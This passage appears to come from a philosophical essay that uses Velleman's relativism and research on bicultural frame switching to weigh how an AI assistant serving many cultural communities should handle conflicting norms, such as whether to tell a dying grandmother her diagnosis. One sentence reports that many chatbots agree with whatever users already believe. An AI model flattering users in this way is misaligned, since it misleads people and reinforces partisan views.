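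Whom the AI deals with would matter too. If it mainly needed other programs to understand it, its reasons would come from whatever those programs had converged on. Velleman expects human communities to arrive at recognisably moral ways of life partly because people dislike pain and separation and value one another's company. Programs might share none of these attitudes. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let their models choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on the letter A, because individual copies already favoured it. Programs with other initial preferences would presumably have settled on something else, and nothing in Velleman's account ensures that those preferences would include any concern for people.

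## People and AI systems that deal with several communities at once

An AI assistant that aimed to be understood would have to make sense to people from many communities on the same day. Velleman mostly sets this problem aside by assuming everyone has only one community. He acknowledges that travel and technology have "scrambled" this picture, but thinks people's need to communicate has not changed.

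In a note, Velleman defines a person's community as the people she needs to deal with, who must therefore accept her as fit to deal with. By this definition, a nurse who speaks English at the hospital and Spanish at home can have two communities. Under his theory, as long as she meets them separately, she should speak English to her patients and Spanish to her parents, because that is how each will understand her.

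Values can be harder to switch than languages. A nurse can speak English at work and Spanish at dinner without conflict. But if her colleagues expect her to take an extra shift when her parents expect her at home, she has to disappoint either her colleagues or her parents.

### How far people switch

Psychologists call people who identify with two cultures bicultural, and say they "switch frames" when they adapt how they think and behave to one culture at a time. *Language as a cultural trigger* describes a classic experiment in which bicultural people expressed more collectivist views after seeing Chinese icons and more individualist views after seeing American symbols. West, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, cite a study in which Mexican Americans described their personalities. Their answers were closer to those of Mexicans when they used Spanish, and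 closer to those of other Americans when they used English. According to *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, Greek-English bilinguals felt concern for a story's main character when they heard the story in Greek, but indifference when they heard it in English.

Moral choices seem to depend less on language. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 52 Catalan-speaking students sixteen moral dilemmas, half in Catalan and half in Spanish. The language made no difference to their answers or to how long they took. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a meta-analysis in which people answering in a foreign language were very slightly more willing to harm one person for a better overall outcome, but only if the harm involved direct contact with the victim.

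These results are weak evidence about people who belong to two communities. Students who speak both Catalan and Spanish usually live among others who do the same, so Velleman wouldn't expect their moral views to change with the language. And someone can learn a foreign language at school without joining a community that speaks it. A better test would be to find a question on which two communities disagree, and ask it in both settings to people who live in both.

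Switching also has drawbacks. West and colleagues asked 127 bicultural people in the United States and Canada to recall an episode from their lives. Those who described an occasion when they had switched remembered feeling less authentic than the others. In a second experiment, 97 white Canadians read about a bicultural man. They thought he was less authentic if he switched, and therefore less likeable, trustworthy and warm, though no less competent.

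So someone who makes himself easy to understand in each of two communities may become harder to trust for anyone who sees him in both. But this reaction depends partly on the community. West and colleagues cite research in which people in Britain, Australia and Germany thought that someone who adapts to the situation has less of a true self, while Japanese participants thought he has more of one. Communities therefore seem to differ in how consistent a person has to be to make sense to them. A bicultural person has to deal with two views of switching between communities as well as two sets of mores.

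Garcha, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, found only eleven relevant studies, with 2,657 participants. People who switched cultural frames reported better relationships and more success at work, but also identity conflicts, lower self-esteem, anxiety and low mood. Much of this evidence doesn't establish whether switching caused these outcomes. For example, discrimination might make people both unhappy and more likely to switch.

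### When two communities want different things

The philosopher Jennifer Morton, in *Cultural Code-Switching* (2014), asks what people should do when the values of their communities conflict. She is mainly concerned with members of disadvantaged minorities who adopt the ways of the middle class because employers reward them. Her invented example is Julia, who grew up in a poor neighbourhood in a Latino family that puts obligations to relatives first. Julia becomes a lawyer at a prestigious firm, and one day she has to choose between the firm's luncheon and looking after her sick cousin's children. Morton describes four ways in which Julia might handle such conflicts:

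- Integration. Julia weighs all her values against one another and arrives at a single set of priorities, in which her career comes first.
- Pretence. She behaves like her colleagues at work but doesn't accept their values.
- Compartmentalisation. She sincerely puts her career first at work, and just as sincerely puts her family first at home.
- Subsumption. She plays the competitive lawyer for the sake of a larger project of her own, such as gaining enough power to stop budget cuts at the schools in her old neighbourhood.

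Morton rejects pretence because what Julia does at work still affects her family. If she keeps choosing luncheons over her cousin, her relatives can fairly say that she doesn't value them much, whatever she privately thinks. Compartmentalisation stops her from judging her conduct at work by the values she holds at home, so the labour market determines how she behaves there. Morton prefers subsumption because it gives Julia a way to tell when she has gone too far. For example, she might refuse to advise a politician who has neglected her old neighbourhood. But Julia could gradually forget why she started playing the part, and Morton admits that she would still face the conflict of values under subsumption.

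On Velleman's view, Julia's family gives her a reason to look after the children, and the firm gives her a reason to go to the luncheon. His comparison with gravity suggests that these reasons might combine, as an object between two planets is subject to a single net pull, since both get their force from the same drive toward sociality. But then the community she depends on more would give her the stronger reason. If the firm controls her income while her family will always forgive her, she would have more reason to go to the luncheon. Morton fears this result because she doesn't want market pressure to determine which values people keep.

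Velleman could also point out that Julia has to make sense to herself, since he counts each person as her own smallest community. This is close to subsumption, because in both cases she judges the demands on her from her own perspective. But Morton wants that perspective to rest on values Julia endorses, while Velleman requires only that it be intelligible. Julia could make sense of herself either as a loyal cousin or as someone who has left her old life behind. Velleman's theory therefore explains why she feels both demands, but she can't use it to decide which one to meet.

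### Three policies for an assistant

An assistant with users in many communities faces a similar problem, and so do its designers, whether or not the assistant has reasons of its own. Suppose a woman in Toronto asks an assistant for help with a letter to her grandmother, who lives abroad. The grandmother has only months to live. Her children know this and have agreed not to tell her, as families there usually do. The woman's friends in Toronto think a patient has a right to know, and she asks the assistant whether she should say something. The designers could choose among three policies:

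- Fit in everywhere. The assistant works out which community a user belongs to and answers as people there would.
- Be openly foreign everywhere. The assistant keeps one character with its own ways, and makes clear that it may not share the user's.
- Help to form a worldwide way of life. The assistant encourages people everywhere to adopt the same ways.

"Always follow local ways", like "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", is a universal rule because it applies in every community, so following it doesn't put relativism into practice. Relativism implies at most that families in the grandmother's town have their own reasons for silence, not that a company in another country should make a product that follows their example. The company may have reasons to do so, such as respect for its customers or a wish to have more of them, but these come from the way of life of the people who run it.

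### Guessing who the user is

To fit in, the assistant has to identify the right community. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of its users come from one community, 20% from a second and 10% from a third, and that users misread it whenever it follows another community's conventions. The table shows how many of every 100 users misread it if it always follows the majority's conventions, and how many misread it if it switches conventions to match each user's community, which it identifies correctly 90% of the time.

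| Community | Users | Misread it if it follows the majority | Misread it if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Smallest | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 10 |

Switching has no advantage over following the majority if the assistant identifies only 70% of users correctly, because assuming that every user belongs to the largest community is also right 70% of the time.

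The mistakes may also fall unevenly across communities, which the average doesn't show. The assistant might identify 95% of the majority correctly but only 60% of everyone else, perhaps because it has learned from less of their writing. Then 3.5 users in the majority and 12 in the smaller communities would misread it. The total of 15.5 is about half what it would be if the assistant never switched, but more than three-quarters of those users would belong to the smaller communities. Also, if people find it three times as bad when an assistant takes them for someone they are not, the ten mistakes in the table do as much harm as the thirty.

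When two communities read the same message, the assistant can identify every reader correctly and still have no wording that fits both groups. The granddaughter may want to post in a family chat that includes her cousins in Toronto and her aunts abroad. If she writes cheerfully that Grandma will be fine, the aunts will understand that she is keeping the family's secret, but the cousins may think that nobody has told her the truth. If she writes openly about the diagnosis, the cousins will find it natural, but the aunts will feel betrayed.

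### What models do when the language changes

Research gives only limited support for the hope that models already fit in with different communities because they have learned from text in many languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' judgements of what is permissible shifted with the language and with how the question expressed moral values. The judgements matched native speakers' values only in some cases, and the pattern differed between languages, so an assistant that changes its answers in this way is inconsistent without fitting in.

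*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers with people's answers in two large international sets of surveys, the World Values Survey and surveys by Pew. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions often came closer to people's answers, but some models tended to give opposite answers. Even the better models sometimes failed on contentious or regional questions, and errors were especially large on topics such as political violence and wife-beating. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But even a perfect match with a survey average wouldn't tell an assistant what a particular grandmother wants to know. Language is also a poor guide to a community, because people speak Spanish in both Madrid and Lima.

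It is also unclear what it would mean for an assistant to fit in. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that earlier research on models and social norms examined only how people treat one another, not how users expect an AI to behave. The two could easily differ. The aunts may expect a granddaughter to keep the secret, yet expect a medical program to answer truthfully when someone asks what a test result means. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) raises the same issue about online support groups for people with an illness. Members developed these norms for human beings, so an AI that follows them may still cause problems. For instance, if members are supposed to speak from experience, a program can comply only by inventing an illness.

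Where an assistant doesn't fit in, its users may adapt to it instead. Falbo and LaCroix (2022), in *Est-ce que Vous Compute?*, use the term "cultural smothering" for hiding part of one's cultural identity because a setting is unwelcoming. They worry that AI systems built on the conventions of dominant groups will put more pressure on minorities to do this, for example in job interviews or at school. They think there may be no technical solution while society remains unequal. In the illustration, the 30 users outside the majority might learn to write like the majority. Nobody would then misread the assistant, and the figures would look perfect, although only those 30 users had changed.

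### One openly foreign character

An assistant that is openly foreign doesn't have to guess. It could tell the granddaughter that it doesn't deceive patients itself, explain why her aunts see silence as a kindness, and help her write a loving letter that doesn't mention the illness. If the grandmother asked about her test results, it wouldn't tell her that all was well. The cousins and the aunts might both disagree with it, but neither group would think it belonged to their community.

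In time people might learn what to expect of assistants, as villagers know what to expect of a monk. West and colleagues found that people distrust those who switch, and a consistent assistant would also avoid that distrust. However, a Japanese user might find it odd that the assistant doesn't adapt.

The end of Velleman's 2015 chapter makes such a character easier to imagine. He distinguishes ideas of agency that leave people on a single track from those that give access to others, as a travel hub does. He thinks Aristotle's was the first kind. He says "ours" includes the others, and he counts this as progress. An assistant with that kind of outlook could explain the aunts' reasons in terms they would accept, without acting on those reasons itself.

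AI developers' published principles come fairly close to this policy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) describes one character for all users. It asks Claude not to tell even white lies, and sets a few limits that no user can remove. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to behave in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant views fairly where people disagree.

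But no character is equally foreign to everyone. A rule against white lies will seem stricter in Java, with its custom of "proper lying", than in the United States. If the designers come from the largest community, the supposedly foreign assistant may follow the majority's conventions. The policy would then be honest only if the assistant told the 70% as well as the 30% that its ways came from a particular community.

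### A worldwide way of life

Velleman briefly considers what would happen if everyone had to be ready to deal with almost anyone. A single way of life might develop in this "global village", and cultural diversity would disappear. He insists that relativism would still be true, because people's reasons would depend on the way of life humanity happened to reach, and humanity could have reached a different one from a different starting point.

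An assistant could contribute to this deliberately, for example by suggesting to families everywhere that they ask healthy relatives how much they would want to know if they became seriously ill. This suggestion isn't neutral, even though it seems a good compromise because the grandmother could choose silence. It puts the patient's own decision ahead of the family's, and where nobody discusses such things, the question alone might frighten her.

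An assistant could also make people more alike without anyone intending it. If it always follows the majority's conventions, it enlarges the majority, and a large enough majority can draw in everyone else, as with the two ways to show anger. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found experimental evidence of this in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, they had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles, and saved the Americans more time than the Indians.

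AI may drive people's views apart even if it makes their writing more alike. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) note in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that many chatbots tend to agree with whatever their users already believe, so partisans would get partisan answers. But they also give a reason to expect chatbots to have less influence than social media. Someone whose feed is full of one opinion may infer that all her friends hold it, whereas she learns nothing about her friends' views from a conversation with a chatbot. On Velleman's account this matters because people converge on the attitudes they expect others around them to have, so a chatbot might change how a user writes long before it changes whom she admires.

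Velleman's theory gives a company little reason to aim for a worldwide way of life, even if one would help more people understand one another and so count as progress by his standard. He thinks such progress "cannot be detected or directed from without".

### Leibo and colleagues: sewing a quilt

Joel Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have made the fullest proposal for AI in a world of lasting disagreement. In their 2024 paper, they try to explain what makes behaviour appropriate. They define conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A norm exists when people in a large group conventionally approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone, which nobody can state exactly. Friends and families also develop their own standards, which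 two people can change between themselves, while strangers have to rely on norms.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply this to the safety of AI. They reject an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, according to which rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the patches together even though people on different patches never come to share the same values. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask "How can we live together?" They recommend four principles:

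- Contextual grounding. Systems should know much more about the situation in which they are working, such as the place, people's roles and local practices.
- Community customisation. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider limits set by society.
- Continual adaptation. Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share the decisions.

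They argue that a single assistant for everyone is bound to be bland, because designers who don't know whether it is talking to someone in a library or a casino have to make it suitable for the stricter place. They would prefer many specialised systems, perhaps built on one general model whose provider maintains basic safety limits.

This would make the guessing problem easier. A hospital in the grandmother's town could set up its own assistant to speak to families as local doctors do, so the assistant wouldn't have to infer anything from the user's language. But the family chat would still have readers in two communities. Customisation also raises the question of who speaks for a community. The hospital and the children may agree to keep silent about the grandmother's illness, while she has no say in how the assistant works. Contextual grounding could help if the assistant knew what she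 wanted, but it requires a great deal of private information, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge.

Their view resembles Velleman's in treating local norms as real rather than as mistakes on the way to a universal truth. But they explain norms by social approval and disapproval, whereas Velleman says social sanctions alone lack the binding force of morality. They also go further than he does, holding that standards of evidence and argument are as local as any other norms. This makes them more vulnerable than Velleman to the charge that relativism refutes itself, because someone whose community has other standards of argument may have no reason to accept theirs.

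They deny that they are relativists and call their position pragmatism. They say that the patterns on a quilt can vary, but its strength always depends on good stitching. This answer holds every community to one standard, that people should manage their disagreements without violent conflict. Velleman has no such standard. His norms of charity and generosity hold within each community, but he describes no norm for relations between communities. Relativism therefore doesn't provide the norm that an assistant working in all of them needs.

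### Limits that hold everywhere

Universalists think some limits on an assistant should be the same wherever people use it. Wife-beating, for example, is one of the survey topics on which models made large errors. But a model that made no errors and adopted each community's attitudes exactly would approve of wife-beating wherever most people did, and might advise a husband on when to do it. For a universalist, the fact that a beating hurts the wife is a reason against it everywhere. She belongs to the same community as her husband and may be using the same assistant, so an appeal to local ways can't show that the assistant is treating both of them properly.

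Relativists can also accept a practical argument against varying the assistant's limits with the user's community. Anyone can say he comes from a place where something is allowed, and the assistant usually can't check. If its limits depended on such claims, people would claim whatever membership got them what they wanted. False claims matter little when the question is about table manners, but they matter a great deal when the user wants help injuring someone.

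Relativists can also support fixed limits because designers, like the Westerner who shelters a girl fleeing the ceremony, can act on their own reasons when they refuse to help with violence. Leibo and colleagues similarly defend the condemnation of war crimes as a way to protect people who disagree with one another, rather than as a timeless truth.

But a relativist's limits would depend on who designed the assistant. If the designers came from a community that saw nothing wrong with beating wives, Velleman might have to say that they had little reason to forbid it. A universalist can say that they ought to forbid it anyway. She can also let the assistant tell the husband that he is wrong, whereas a relativist could only let it say that it won't help him.

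The universalist still has to decide how many limits to set, and a rule that every patient must hear every diagnosis would be hard to defend. She might start from the principle that people should get the information they want about their own lives. Some grandmothers would then be told their diagnosis and others would not, much as if doctors fitted in with local custom, but the decision would depend on what each grandmother wants. If a grandmother once told her doctor that she wanted to know everything, the universalist would give this more weight than what families in the town usually do. Velleman could do the same only if the grandmother's wish counted as a reason in the way of life that she and her children share.
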